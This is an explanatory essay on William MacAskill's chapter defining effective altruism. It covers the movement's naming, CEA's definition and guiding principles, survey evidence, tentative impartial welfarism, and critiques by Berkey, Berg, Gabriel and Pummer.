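# MacAskill's "The Definition of Effective Altruism"

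## Where the definition came from and what it says

Effective altruism is a social movement and field of research whose members try to find out which uses of money and time do the most good and then act on what they find. They give to charities that fight malaria and extreme poverty, campaign against factory farming, and work to reduce the risk of human extinction. "The Definition of Effective Altruism" is William MacAskill's attempt to state precisely what the name covers. It is the first of fifteen academic essays in *Effective Altruism: Philosophical Issues*, which the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Theron Pummer edited for Oxford University Press in 2019.

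MacAskill, a moral philosopher, wrote the chapter as an insider. He co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that started in Oxford in 2011, and the two groups that joined to form it: Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity, and 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice. He was an associate professor at Oxford and is now a senior research fellow at the research organisation Forethought, according to his staff profile there.

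In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2019) argued that academics could not usefully debate effective altruism without agreeing on what it was. He thought many critics had in mind something quite different from what its members meant. He hoped a definition would let readers tell which objections, if sound, would leave effective altruism with little or no place in a moral life, and which were disputes within effective altruism about how to do the most good.

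An exchange in the comments under *Effective altruism* (2013), a blog post by the charity evaluator GiveWell, illustrates the problem. A reader complained that effective altruists would neglect malnutrition, because GiveWell had too little data to recommend any nutrition charity. Another commenter, Jeff Kaufman, replied that people who do less good than they could are falling short of effective altruism, so the reader should tell them to do it better rather than blame the idea. Whether that reply is fair depends on what effective altruism is. If it is a list of favoured charities and methods, the complaint is a valid objection to it, but if it is the attempt to do the most good, the complaint contributes to that attempt.

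### The name and five early definitions

The name "effective altruism" was chosen years before there was an agreed definition. In 2011 Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours were about to register as a single charity and needed a name for it. MacAskill dates the vote to 3 December 2011 and lists the seventeen people who took part, including the philosophers Toby Ord and Nick Beckstead. They were naming an organisation, and nobody wrote down an official definition of the phrase. It had appeared online by 2003, and other names were still in contention after the vote. Kaufman (2012), in *A Name for a Movement?*, listed "Smart Giving", "Optimal Philanthropy" and "Efficient Charity" as rivals and was leaning towards "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving". By February 2013 he had added a note that the community seemed to have settled on "Effective Altruism".

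People then defined it as they saw fit. MacAskill compares five of these definitions. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, wrote one for the 2013 blog post. Two others come from MacAskill's own book *Doing Good Better* (2015) and the philosopher Peter Singer's essay in Boston Review's *The logic of effective altruism* (2015). The last two come from a 2016 web page called "Introduction to Effective Altruism" and from Wikipedia. All five involve maximizing, or doing as much of something as possible. They differ on three other points, one of which concerns normative claims, meaning claims about what people ought to do or have reason to do. For example, "you ought to pay for bednets" is normative, but "bednets prevent malaria" is not.

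| Definition | Doing good or benefiting others | Normative claim or project | Mentions evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell, 2013 | Doing good | Project | No |
| *Doing Good Better*, 2015 | Doing good ("the biggest difference") | Project | Yes |
| Singer in Boston Review, 2015 | Doing good | Normative claim | No |
| "Introduction to Effective Altruism", 2016 | Helping others | Project (research field and community) | Yes |
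| Wikipedia | Benefiting others | Project (philosophy and movement) | Yes |

Singer is the only one who states a duty. He wrote that effective altruism rests on the idea that "we should do the most good we can". The same words appear in the preface to his 2015 book, *The Most Good You Can Do*, where he sets the duty at two levels. A minimally acceptable ethical life means using a substantial part of one's spare resources to do good, and a fully ethical life means doing the most good one can. He adds that very few effective altruists claim to reach the higher level and that most are somewhere in between. By this standard, a comfortably off person who gives nothing away is failing in a duty. Karnofsky's wording describes trying to do as much good as possible with each dollar and hour, so it implies only that this person isn't taking part.

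That contrast is somewhat overstated, because MacAskill is classifying single sentences. The next line of the GiveWell post calls effective altruism "a way of thinking about morality that insists on maximization", which sounds closer to a moral outlook than to a hobby or a research programme. The excerpt also doesn't mention evidence, but the post goes on to discuss research and open debate at some length. MacAskill partly concedes this, noting that only the 2016 web page has the grammatical form of a definition and that he puts little weight on exact phrasing in texts for a general audience.

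### How CEA came to write its own

Work on the definition began after a dispute over one group's conduct. In October 2016 several members of the movement published an open letter documenting misleading publicity, fake grassroots support and dubious hiring practices by Intentional Insights, a group that presented itself as part of effective altruism. MacAskill (2016), in *Setting Community Norms and Values*, replied on CEA's behalf by cutting all association with the group, then discussed the wider problem that nobody had the standing to deal with such cases. CEA had discussed a three-month ban from the EA Forum, the movement's online discussion board, and thought the conduct easily bad enough to warrant one, but MacAskill held back because he doubted that CEA had the legitimacy to impose it. He also worried that the term "effective altruism", left alone, might come to mean any sort of do-gooding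 with "a passing nod to using data".

MacAskill proposed a set of guiding principles for the whole movement and a community panel to assess egregious violations of them. The panel would first make recommendations to the offender and, if that failed, to everyone else.

The comments were friendly but raised many objections. One reader, playing devil's advocate, argued that written rules give dishonest people loopholes, while public censure mostly affects incompetent people, who then leave and take their friends with them. The reader added that feminism and environmentalism have no such panel because their members do not agree on where authority lies. MacAskill had said that other societies usually do have a similar body, but he later withdrew the comparison. Another commenter replied that professional associations discipline their members all the time. The objection most relevant to a definition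 came from a reader who questioned one of MacAskill's examples of abuse, in which people use the label for activities that effective altruist reasoning "clearly" would not support. The reader asked who would decide this, since members argue endlessly about what that reasoning supports.

In its 2017 announcement, which MacAskill wrote, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) gave up on a document that would speak for everyone. Instead, it set out its own understanding of effective altruism and invited others to adopt it. The panel shrank to four people, who would advise CEA on its own decisions and had no authority to judge anyone else. MacAskill still hoped that a shared wording would prevent dilution, as when someone counts giving five dollars a month to a charity with low overheads as effective altruism. He also wanted to keep the idea from being narrowed to "earning to give" (taking a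 well-paid job in order to donate) and donating only to charities backed by randomized trials.

CEA's published definition describes effective altruism as using "evidence and reason" to work out how people can "benefit others as much as possible", and then acting on the answer. On the three points in the table, CEA therefore chose benefiting others, a project, and evidence.

MacAskill (2017) had already published an almost identical sentence on 31 January 2017 in *Effective Altruism*, his introduction to a special issue of the journal *Essays in Philosophy*. The one difference is that he called effective altruism "the project of" doing these things, where CEA's text has the looser "about". "About" reads better on a website, but it leaves out his main philosophical point, that effective altruism is a project. He explained this by comparing it to science, which is also an activity and not a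 fixed body of claims. A physicist can give up any particular theory and still be doing physics. The introduction also calls the aims of effective altruism welfarist, impartial and maximising, without the "tentatively" that came later.

Alongside the definition CEA published five guiding principles, which the Centre for Effective Altruism still lists on its website:

- Commitment to others: taking other people's wellbeing very seriously and being willing to take "significant personal action" for it, with each person deciding what that amounts to.
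- Scientific mindset: acting on the best available evidence and reasoning, and looking for informed criticism of one's own views.
- Openness: committing to no particular cause, group of beneficiaries or method in advance.
- Integrity: being honest and trustworthy, and following the rules of good conduct that let communities thrive.
- Collaborative spirit: treating people with different values and backgrounds kindly and respectfully.

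These principles describe how members of the community should behave and are not part of the definition. The willingness to make a serious personal effort, which many outsiders would consider central to effective altruism, appears only among the principles.

Nine organisations initially endorsed the text, including 80,000 Hours, Animal Charity Evaluators and The Life You Can Save. Five individuals also endorsed it, on their own behalf rather than their employers': Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, the co-founders of GiveWell; Ord; Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; and Singer. CEA's current list has eleven organisations and the same five people. Singer's endorsement is interesting because the definition leaves out the duty he had included in his own two years earlier. The language on his newsletter has moved in the same direction. In *The critics of the effective altruism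 movement don’t understand it*, Jamil (2026) presents the movement as focused on the question of how to do the most good possible with the resources we have.

### The two-part definition

The 2019 chapter explains a definition that CEA had already published. MacAskill led the drafting of that definition, with significant help from Rob Bensinger and Julia Wise, CEA's community liaison. He describes it as closer to official than any other. CEA wrote it for the general public and gave up some precision to keep it readable, so MacAskill offers philosophers a more precise version in two parts.

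Part (i) is using evidence and careful reasoning to find out "how to maximize the good with a given unit of resources", where "the good" tentatively means wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally. Part (ii) is using those findings to try to improve the world. MacAskill calls part (i) an intellectual project, or research field, and part (ii) a practical project, or social movement. For example, comparing the cost of preventing a death through different health programmes belongs to part (i), and donating based on that comparison belongs to part (ii).

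MacAskill changed "benefit others" in CEA's wording to "the good" because he did not want to exclude the view that creating a new happy life makes the world better. Some philosophers hold this view even though they think such a life benefits nobody, since the person would otherwise never have existed to miss out. Read literally, CEA's phrase would exclude it.

MacAskill attaches four labels to the definition. One is *non-normative*, which means that effective altruism consists of the two projects and includes no claim that anyone ought to take them up. He left such claims out partly so that people with very different moral views could join in.

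In MacAskill's definition, *maximizing* means getting the most good out of "a given unit of resources". It does not cover setting aside more money or time, though that is another way to do more good. A student who gives away £50 a year and chooses the recipient with great care is practising effective altruism in his sense. A banker who gives half her salary to the first charity that asks is not, although she may well do more good than the student.

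MacAskill uses *science-aligned* to cover evidence from randomized controlled trials, surveys, regressions and simple fact-finding, along with theoretical models and rigorous argument. He includes models and argument because experiments cannot settle most questions in ethics or decision theory. Some critics have taken effective altruists to rely only on randomized controlled trials, in which researchers assign people by chance to receive a programme or go without it and then compare the groups. MacAskill agrees that this would be naive, since no one can run a trial to find the probability of human extinction over the next two centuries.

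The last label, *tentatively impartial and welfarist*, combines two ideas. Welfarism is the view that how good an outcome is depends only on the wellbeing of individuals, so a painting or a rainforest matters only insofar as it affects some creature's wellbeing. Impartiality means counting everyone's wellbeing equally, whoever and wherever they are. MacAskill states the combined view formally and adopts it as a working assumption. He says he would revise the definition if the community became convinced that the best way to do good might well involve promoting something besides wellbeing.

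The combination of maximizing, impartiality and welfarism looks a lot like utilitarianism, the moral theory that people ought always to do whatever produces the greatest total wellbeing. MacAskill grants the resemblance but denies that they are the same. A utilitarian must give up her own interests whenever others would gain more than she loses, but his definition doesn't require this. Nor does it require anyone to measure the good by adding up wellbeing, so a person who gives extra weight to the worst off can pursue both projects.

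The other difference concerns means. Many moral views include side constraints, limits that people may not cross even to do more good. In the standard example, a surgeon could save five patients by killing one healthy visitor for the organs. On a view with side constraints, the visitor's rights rule this out, while a utilitarian can object only by pointing to further bad consequences. MacAskill says effective altruists are open to any means of doing good that violates no side constraint. That qualification comes from his commentary and the community's norms, and is not in CEA's sentence or the two-part definition.

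## MacAskill's case for a definition without moral claims

MacAskill thinks that defining effective altruism is a kind of engineering, not an attempt to discover a truth about morality. Scientists look for general truths about the world, he points out, while engineers use those truths to build things that benefit society. Most moral philosophers resemble scientists because they try to find out what is right or good. But a philosopher can also work like an engineer and design a new moral concept that would improve the world if enough people used it.

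MacAskill judges the definition by two tests. First, it should match what people in the movement do and how the movement's leaders understand effective altruism. Second, it should have public value, which means being broad enough for people with many moral views to accept or use, yet definite enough that using it leads them to do more good. *Defining Effective Altruism* (MacAskill 2019), an abridged version of the chapter for the EA Forum, mentions only the practice of people who would describe themselves as engaging in effective altruism in its first test.

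The tests can conflict. If nearly every member believed in a strict duty to give, a definition that mentioned the duty would fit the movement best, but it would put off everyone who rejects the duty and so have less public value. MacAskill says balancing the tests is tricky and gives no rule for such a case.

### Leaving out duties

The definition could make a moral claim by including a sacrifice component, a clause stating how much people must give. MacAskill's examples are a duty to use as many of one's resources as possible to do the most good, and a milder duty to use at least a tenth of one's money or time that way. He begins his case against such a clause with a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders.

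| Proposal put to leaders in 2015 | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Include a sacrifice component | 12.5% | 80% |
| Make the definition normative | 20% | 70% |
| Include welfarism and impartiality | 52.5% | 25% |

MacAskill doesn't report how many leaders answered or how the organisers picked them. All six figures are consistent with a group of 40, in which case 32 people would have opposed a sacrifice component and 5 would have wanted one. The result is good evidence of what those leaders wanted, but weaker evidence that the definition fits practice, because people who run a movement may prefer a wording that helps it grow.

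Ordinary members leaned the other way. MacAskill argues that only some of them believe in an obligation, while others take part because it gives their lives meaning. He cites a 2017 survey of 1,843 members, in which 56.5% said they thought of effective altruism as a "moral duty" or "obligation" and 37.7% as an "opportunity". It is awkward that a definition meant to fit the movement omits a view most respondents held, but his argument requires only that members disagree. Even if most blood donors thought that giving blood was a duty, blood donation would still be an activity rather than a moral claim. A definition that included the duty would misdescribe more than a third of the respondents, whereas people who feel a duty can accept one that leaves it out.

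The 56.5% is also hard to interpret. In the 2015 community survey, which was separate from the leaders' survey, 42% chose "both", 34% "opportunity" and 21% "obligation". The organisers then dropped "both" and added "moral duty". Gertsch, who wrote up the 2017 results, noted that about as many people chose "moral duty" as had previously chosen "both", which would leave only about 15% for "obligation". Several readers could not tell "moral duty" from "obligation", and a member of the survey team conceded the wording was "certainly not good as a survey question".

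Neither survey used a random sample. McGeoch and Hurford, who ran the 2017 survey, contacted more than 300 people and groups, let anyone pass the link on, and counted everyone who could "however loosely" be described as an effective altruist. They warned readers not to treat the answers as typical of the movement. The volunteer team .impact had also warned that the 2,352 effective altruists in its 2015 survey were probably unrepresentative. Surveys like these can show that both attitudes are common among people engaged enough to reply, but not which one most members hold.

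The ecumenical argument carries more weight. MacAskill writes that most plausible moral views accept that people have a pro tanto reason to promote the good, meaning a reason that other reasons can outweigh. These views also accept that wellbeing has some value. Anyone who holds such a view can use research on how to do the most good with £100, but far fewer people would agree on how much a nurse with three children and a childless banker must each give.

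MacAskill also cites Giving What We Can's experience with recruitment. The group at first presented its 10% pledge as both an obligation and an opportunity, and the people involved found that "opportunity" worked much better. He suggests that this might explain why the group led so many people to take Singer's views on obligation seriously, decades after Singer first published them. The evidence is anecdotal and bears only on public value, since people could still have a duty to give even if they respond better to an invitation than to a demand.

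Dropping the duty has a drawback, which Singer brought out in an exchange with Karnofsky. EA Forum's *Excited vs. obligatory altruism* quotes Karnofsky as saying that he and his colleagues are passionate about effective altruism itself. Singer asked what Karnofsky would do if he woke up with a passion for working in a soup kitchen and little for GiveWell, where he would do much more good. Karnofsky replied that it would be a tough decision and that he might well choose the soup kitchen. Singer took the difficulty as a sign that reason, and not just passion, was guiding him. Under MacAskill's definition, if Karnofsky left for the soup kitchen, he would no longer be using his career for effective altruism, but the definition does not imply that he ought to have stayed.

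MacAskill's remaining reason is that a definition centred on sacrifice would direct readers back to philosophers' long-running debate about how much people must give. He thinks the question of how to do the most good with whatever people do give is more neglected and arguably more important.

Treating effective altruism as a project also allows people to take part to different degrees. MacAskill and Pummer (2020), in *Effective Altruism*, their entry in the *International Encyclopedia of Ethics*, compare being an effective altruist to being a fast runner, who sometimes runs slower than she could. Genuinely trying to do the most good is enough, even if the attempt fails. Aaron Gertler, commenting on the Forum version, raised the harder case of a donor who gives a tenth of his income to a malaria charity on GiveWell's advice, thinks it is probably not the best option, and doesn't want to spend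 time looking for a better one. Gertler counted him as practising effective altruism and so doubted that maximizing was essential to it. His was a minority view in an informal poll, in which 30 people said their working definition was largely about maximizing and 3 said it was not.

A definition could demand no sacrifice and still contain a conditional obligation, one that applies only to people who have chosen to do good. MacAskill considers the claim that anyone using resources to do good ought to choose whatever does the most good, within side constraints. Someone who gives £1,000 to a mediocre charity would violate this obligation, even though someone who gives nothing would not. He admits that the case for leaving it out is weaker. The leaders opposed any normative element by a smaller margin, and his main argument is again that the definition should be ecumenical. On some reasonable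 views, giving is optional and so is giving effectively. Even people who accept the duty disagree about its limits. Suppose a woman has given most of her wealth to highly effective charities and wants to leave her last £500 to the hospice that nursed her father. MacAskill thinks any ruling on such cases would be highly controversial, and philosophers including Pummer have debated these duties at length.

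The weakest option would be to state only that people have some reason to do as much good as possible. MacAskill rejects it as too thin to be interesting. He thinks effective altruists are distinctive for choosing to ask how to do the most good and for the answers they reach.

Yet his own argument relies on something close to this claim, since he recommends the project to people of many moral views by arguing that they all recognise a reason to promote the good. MacAskill and Pummer end their entry with a fuller version of the claim. They say that people have reason to benefit everyone else, and that the greater the benefit, the stronger the reason, provided that other things are equal and nothing outweighs it. They call this an "ecumenical basis for effective altruism". It gives people a reason to take up the project but is not part of the project's definition, so someone who denied it could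 still practise effective altruism, perhaps as a hobby.

### Which view of the good

MacAskill's definition leaves out duties but still needs an account of "the good" that is neither too broad nor too narrow. If effective altruism were the attempt to do the most good on any view of the good, white supremacists could count as practising it. A definition tied to a single theory, such as the view that only the total of pleasure minus pain matters, would exclude most moral outlooks and misrepresent a community that constantly argues about what makes outcomes good.

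He also considers admitting every "reasonable" view. That would require defining "reasonable", and it would fit practice badly, because the leading research organisations focus on wellbeing and count everyone's interests equally. He doubts that the community will soon fund art or biodiversity for its own sake, or correct an injustice when it could do more good elsewhere. His solution is tentative impartial welfarism, which he acknowledges had the narrowest support of the three choices put to the leaders.

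MacAskill states the view formally. Two worlds with the same finite set of individuals are equally good if one can pair each individual in the first world with exactly one in the second who has the same level of wellbeing, leaving nobody out. The two members of a pair need not be the same person.

Suppose that Ann and Ben are the only people. In world A, Ann's wellbeing is 9 and Ben's is 3, and in world B their levels are swapped. Ann in A matches Ben in B at 9, and Ben in A matches Ann in B at 3. Everyone has a match at the same level, so A and B are equally good. MacAskill and Pummer give a similar example with three people and add that nobody needs to know anything more about the people to reach this verdict.

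This condition rules out several views. If Ann is a compatriot and Ben a foreigner, someone who gives extra weight to compatriots' wellbeing will prefer A. If Ann is a murderer and Ben is innocent, someone who thinks people should fare as they deserve will prefer B. If a rare orchid survives only in A, and its survival affects nobody's wellbeing, someone who values species for their own sake will prefer A. MacAskill mentions compatriots, biodiversity and art. He doesn't mention desert, but its exclusion follows from his wording.

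The remaining views can still conflict, for example about a third world, C, where Ann and Ben both have 6. Each row below gives the scores under a simple version of one moral view, with higher scores for better worlds.

| View and scoring rule | A (9, 3) | B (3, 9) | C (6, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: add up wellbeing | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Prioritarian: add up square roots, so that gains to the worse off count more | 4.73 | 4.73 | 4.90 |
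| Egalitarian: total minus half the gap | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Sufficientarian: number of people above 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Favouring Ann as a compatriot: her wellbeing counts double | 21 | 15 | 18 |

The top four rules satisfy the condition because they give A and B the same score, although only some of them rank C higher. Only the rule that favours Ann violates the condition.

### Testing the condition

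MacAskill does not discuss the following problems, which come from applying his wording literally. First, the condition does not imply that more wellbeing is better. Someone who thought the world improves as people become more miserable would still rank A and B equally. MacAskill's informal statement that doing good is "about promoting wellbeing" excludes this person, but he offers the formal condition as more precise. He could fix the problem by adding that a world is better if someone gains and nobody loses.

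The condition also applies only to worlds with the same individuals. Preventing human extinction changes who will ever exist, so the condition doesn't apply to the main comparison behind that work. MacAskill may well have intended this, since he wants to admit rival views in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. But the restriction also admits some racist preferences. For example, if two worlds differ only in which of two equally happy children is born, one white and one black, they contain different individuals, so a white supremacist could prefer the white child's birth without violating the formal condition. Extending the condition to any two worlds with the same number of people would fix this, but it would exclude philosophers who think that some worlds with different people cannot be ranked against each other.

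The limit to finite numbers has a better justification. Suppose that infinitely many people have a wellbeing of 10 and infinitely many have 0, and every second person at 0 rises to 10. Infinitely many people gain and nobody loses. But each level still has infinitely many people, so everyone in the first world can be paired with someone at the same level in the second, and without the limit the two worlds would have to be equally good.

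Animals raise a more serious difficulty, because the movement tries to help them too. If a chicken takes Ben's place, someone who gives human wellbeing twice the weight of chicken wellbeing will score A at 21 and B at 15. These are the same scores that the person who favours compatriots gives, so the condition excludes this view too. Yet MacAskill writes in the chapter that tentative impartial welfarism allows for different views of "how to weight the wellbeing of different creatures".

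In the Forum version, MacAskill instead refers to different views about how to compare wellbeing across species, and these do fit the condition. A person can believe that even the best chicken life falls far below 9 on a scale shared with humans and still count each unit of wellbeing equally, because her disagreement is about how much wellbeing chickens have. MacAskill posted that version in July 2019, a month before the date on the book's final proofs. He does not explain the difference, so it is unclear whether he had noticed the problem.

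He also appears to contradict himself about views on which things besides wellbeing have value. In one part of the chapter he writes that his definition excludes these views, and in another that effective altruism is compatible with them. MacAskill and Pummer's entry offers a way to reconcile the two claims. Because effective altruism is a project, a person can take it up while believing that other things matter, and can pursue those things in separate projects. For example, a botanist might pay for bednets as an effective altruist and also fund an orchid reserve because she thinks orchids are valuable in themselves. Funding the reserve would not count as effective altruism under the definition, but she could be an effective altruist without giving up her belief about orchids.

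Some tension remains, because part (i) of the definition is about maximizing "the good", and the botanist doesn't think that wellbeing is all there is to it. MacAskill answers that, in the world as it is, the best ways of promoting wellbeing are broadly the best ways of promoting the good, which is an empirical claim that could prove false. In his 2017 introduction, he quoted the philosopher Derek Parfit's remark that utilitarians, egalitarians and prioritarians would all agree in practice because the stakes are so high. But those are all views about how to distribute wellbeing, so their agreement does not help to show that the botanist would agree. If the claim proved false and MacAskill revised the definition to cover other goods, he would need another way to exclude white supremacists.

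### Is it just utilitarianism?

MacAskill's reply to the objection that effective altruism is the same as utilitarianism depends on his definition making no moral claims. He cites the philosopher John Gray, who wrote of "utilitarian effective altruists", and Giles Fraser, who described the movement's big idea as a broadly utilitarian approach to doing good. MacAskill and Pummer call equating the two a category mistake, because utilitarianism is a theory about which acts are right and effective altruism is something people do.

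The critics have a stronger case about the membership. In the 2017 community survey, 52.8% of respondents leaned towards utilitarianism and another 12.6% towards another form of consequentialism, the family of theories on which only outcomes determine whether an act is right. Virtue ethics drew 5.2% and deontology, which centres on duties and rights, 3.9%, while 25.5% had no opinion or didn't know the terms. MacAskill warns that some respondents may have misunderstood the question, since one told him he had taken "utilitarianism" to mean any theory that a utility function can represent. The sample may also lean towards consequentialists. McGeoch and Hurford compared it with a survey of 5,500 readers of the blog Slate Star Codex and found that consequentialism was more common in their own. Dullaghan (2019), in *EA Survey 2019 Series*, reported that 80.7% identified with consequentialism two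 years later, but that survey offered four answers instead of five, so the figures do not establish a rise.

Effective altruism can have a mostly consequentialist community without being the same thing as utilitarianism. Critics could still make the milder complaint that such a community will tend to choose questions and methods that suit consequentialists, and the category mistake reply does not address that complaint.

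The definition's wording matters most for side constraints. Its two parts do not mention them, so someone who carefully researches bednets and then robs a bank to buy them appears to meet it. A reader of *Defining Effective Altruism* objected that the definition commits people to consequentialism unless considerations besides the findings of part (i) can guide action under part (ii). This objection goes too far, because a definition that contains no moral claims does not imply that the robbery is permissible. But the definition does count the robber as an effective altruist, which few members would accept.

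In their encyclopedia entry, MacAskill and Pummer consider the objection that people have duties not to harm, steal or lie, and duties to put friends and family first, all of which can conflict with doing the most good. They first answer that nobody has to pursue effective altruism in every part of life. They find this unsatisfactory because a person who did pursue it all the time would still violate those duties. They therefore define effective altruism as trying to find out how to do the most good, and on that basis trying to do it, "without violating constraints".

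The bank robber no longer qualifies once that clause is added. The clause does not specify the constraints, so a utilitarian who believes there are none can accept it too. The same Forum reader raised a practical difficulty that the clause does not resolve. Researchers looking for the very best option may study only the leading candidates, and if a constraint rules those out, they may have little to say about which permissible option is best.

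## The case that effective altruism does make moral claims

MacAskill and Pummer added the clause about constraints to deal with people who would do wrong in order to do good. Other critics worry instead that someone could meet the definition without caring about anybody.

Imagine a retired actuary, Martin, who enjoys ranking things. He used to rank cricketers, and now he ranks charities by the number of deaths they prevent per £1,000. He finds this dull without real money at stake, so every December he gives £2,000 to the top charity. His methods are excellent, and over the years his donations save several lives. But Martin doesn't think it matters whether those people live, and if he got bored and went back to ranking cricketers, he wouldn't think anything had been lost.

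Martin uses evidence and careful reasoning to find out how to do the most good with £2,000 and then acts on the answer, so he appears to carry out both of MacAskill's projects. But most people would hesitate to call him an altruist. If they are right, effective altruism seems to include the belief that helping people is important, which is a moral claim.

In their encyclopedia entry, MacAskill and Pummer discuss a similar case, a researcher who looks for the best ways to do good but doesn't intend to do any. They grant that some people may find it odd to count this researcher as taking part in effective altruism, and they don't take a position. They say more firmly that nobody has to regard charitable work as obligatory in order to do the research.

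MacAskill could accept that Martin is doing effective altruism. He designed the concept to be useful, and Martin's money buys as many bednets as anyone else's. The comparison with science in MacAskill's 2017 introduction supports this reply, because a chemist who works only for the salary is still doing chemistry. The comparison helps less with the word "altruism", which normally describes a person's motives.

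A better reply is that Martin lacks concern for people, and that concern is different from a moral belief. Suppose his neighbour Joan is a philosopher who thinks all moral claims are false. Children's deaths still upset her, and she gives a fifth of her income to prevent as many as she can. Most people would call Joan an effective altruist. So the hobby case is a good argument for adding a motive to the definition, but not a moral claim.

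In *Why Ten Percent?*, Berg (2023) argues that effective altruists make moral claims when they criticise how other people give. People may take up pottery as a career, as a serious hobby or a few times a year, and they do nothing wrong by ignoring it. If effective altruism is optional in the same way, she argues, its members have no grounds for criticising people who give to other things. Yet they routinely do. Singer condemned the entertainment magnate David Geffen's multimillion-dollar gift to Lincoln Center, a New York arts complex, and MacAskill criticised the ice bucket challenge, a 2014 fundraising craze for research into motor neurone disease.

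Berg also asks why effective altruism, if it is only a project, should come with a standard of giving 10% of income. MacAskill can easily answer this, because the figure comes from Giving What We Can's pledge, not from the definition. He would find it harder to explain the criticism of outsiders.

### Berkey's core commitments

Stein (2024) lists "substantive moral commitments" among the things effective altruism includes. In *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism*, the philosopher Brian Berkey makes the most detailed attempt to identify them. He looks at what effective altruists encourage and what they criticise, and asks which beliefs would make sense of both.

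They encourage people to give to charities that evaluators recommend, live modestly, choose careers for the good they can do, and help find out what works. They criticise spending heavily on luxuries, giving to rich universities or the local opera house, favouring a cause because of a personal connection, and donating without checking the evidence. Berkey infers three commitments:

- Strong interest-based reasons: other people's needs and interests give us strong reasons to act. This explains why effective altruists recommend bednets and deworming by pointing to what the recipients gain.
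- Cosmopolitan impartiality: everyone's needs and interests matter equally, wherever they live, so there are strong reasons to send charitable money where it will do the most good.
- Evidence-based decision making: people should gather as much evidence as is worth the cost and, as far as they can, let it guide their efforts to improve the world.

These commitments exclude a lot of people. On Berkey's account, a donor is not an effective altruist if she thinks she has at least as much reason to help fellow citizens as foreigners, even when the foreign charity clearly does more good. Someone who has never thought about the matter isn't one either. Martin is also excluded, because he doesn't think that other people's interests give him strong reasons to do anything.

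Berkey thinks effective altruists can still disagree about many moral questions. An effective altruist can believe in rights that nobody may violate for the greater good, give priority to the worst off, or be a libertarian who objects to tax-funded aid. She must care about future people who will exist whatever we do, but she can deny that there is any reason to bring more happy people into existence, and so reject the usual case for preventing extinction. She can even give an animal's suffering less weight than equal human suffering because animals have simpler minds, but only modestly less. Berkey is more permissive here than MacAskill, whose formal condition, read literally, allows no discount.

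Later in the paper Berkey adds a fourth commitment, that well-off people have at least some unconditional obligation to help, one that applies whether or not they have chosen to do good. Without it, he argues, effective altruists would have no basis for criticising a rich person who spends everything on herself. He sets no percentage, but he thinks a multimillionaire who gives away a tenth of one per cent of her income, however carefully, "cannot plausibly claim to be an effective altruist". To be one, in his view, she must build a serious commitment to everyone's equal importance into her life as a whole, which he expects to require significant sacrifices. Under MacAskill's definition she already qualifies, since she is doing as much good as she can with the money she gives.

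The argument for this fourth commitment is weaker than the rest. Berkey derives it from cosmopolitan impartiality, but he first introduces impartiality as a view about where people have strong reasons to direct charitable money. Someone can accept that view and still think she does nothing wrong by keeping her money. He reaches an obligation only by restating impartiality as the view that everyone ought, to some degree, to be committed to the equal importance of all. Many members who call effective altruism an "opportunity" would presumably reject the restated version, and Berkey would have to say they are not effective altruists.

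Members' criticisms also don't show that effective altruism itself makes moral claims. Lung specialists urge people to stop smoking, but "you ought not to smoke" is not part of the science of lungs. Similarly, MacAskill can say that Singer criticised Geffen on the basis of Singer's own moral views, which many members happen to share. Berkey drafted his paper before MacAskill's chapter appeared and doesn't discuss it in detail, saying only in a note that his view is inconsistent with MacAskill's.

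Berkey agrees that a broad definition helps recruitment, but he wants the definition to include the moral claims because he thinks breadth also has drawbacks. A movement that tries to please everyone finds it harder to defend the controversial claims that attracted its early members. Outsiders can't easily tell it from similar movements, members who disagree about basic values find it harder to work together, and it may end up committed to contradictory claims. In Berkey's view, if effective altruists stopped saying that other people ought to change how they spend and give, they would just be people who happen to like certain good causes, closer to a social club than a movement. He finds it hard to imagine anyone in the civil rights movement thinking that support for its values was morally optional.

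That comparison favours his side, because civil rights campaigners were demanding that people stop wronging others. The open-source software movement is a counterexample. Some of its members think it is wrong to keep source code secret, while others think only that sharing code produces better programs, and the two groups have worked together for decades. Berkey concedes in a note that his point depends on what a social movement is, which philosophers have written little about.

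Berkey also had to answer critics who think effective altruism has much more moral content than he thinks it has. In *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*, Iason Gabriel (2017) distinguished thin and thick versions of the doctrine. The thin version, which fits many moral theories, is that people should do as much good as they can, which means putting a large part of their spare resources towards it. The thick version, as John Danaher summarised it for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, adds welfarism, a consequentialist approach to decisions and an insistence on strong evidence. Berkey replies that if people who accept only the thin version are effective altruists, then the thin version is effective altruism, and the thick version describes what many members also believe. This is a good answer, and MacAskill could use the same reasoning against Berkey. Even Gabriel's thin version contains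 a "should", and if people who reject that "should" can be effective altruists, it isn't part of effective altruism either.

### Duties that start when someone gives

Some philosophers have looked for a moral claim that would permit people to keep their money but still condemn careless giving. In his 2016 article *Whether and Where to Give*, Theron Pummer defends one with an imaginary rescue. One runaway train is heading for a single stranger and another for a hundred. A bystander can stop either train, but not both, by putting her arm on the track, and she will lose the arm either way.

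Pummer assumes that losing an arm is too much to demand of the bystander, so she may either do nothing or save the hundred people. But he thinks it would be wrong for her to save only the one, because she could save the hundred by making the same sacrifice. His general principle is that it is wrong to do something much worse than an available alternative if the better act would require no greater sacrifice from you and everything else is equal.

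The philosopher Jeff McMahan objects that this has a strange result. If one bystander does nothing and another gives up an arm to save one person, only the bystander who saved someone has acted wrongly. Pummer replies that whether an act is wrong can depend on the alternatives. Saving one person would be fine if nobody else were in danger, but this bystander refuses to save ninety-nine more people when doing so would require no further sacrifice.

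The same reasoning applies to donations. In an example effective altruists often use, $40,000 will either train one guide dog in the United States or pay for operations that restore the sight of 2,000 people with trachoma, an eye disease. (Berg notes that some effective altruists have disputed the comparison.) Suppose a donor wants to help blind people and doesn't mind how. Pummer's principle implies that she may keep the $40,000 but may not spend it on the dog. If she loves dogs, though, Pummer counts giving up the dog charity as a loss to her, so the principle no longer applies.

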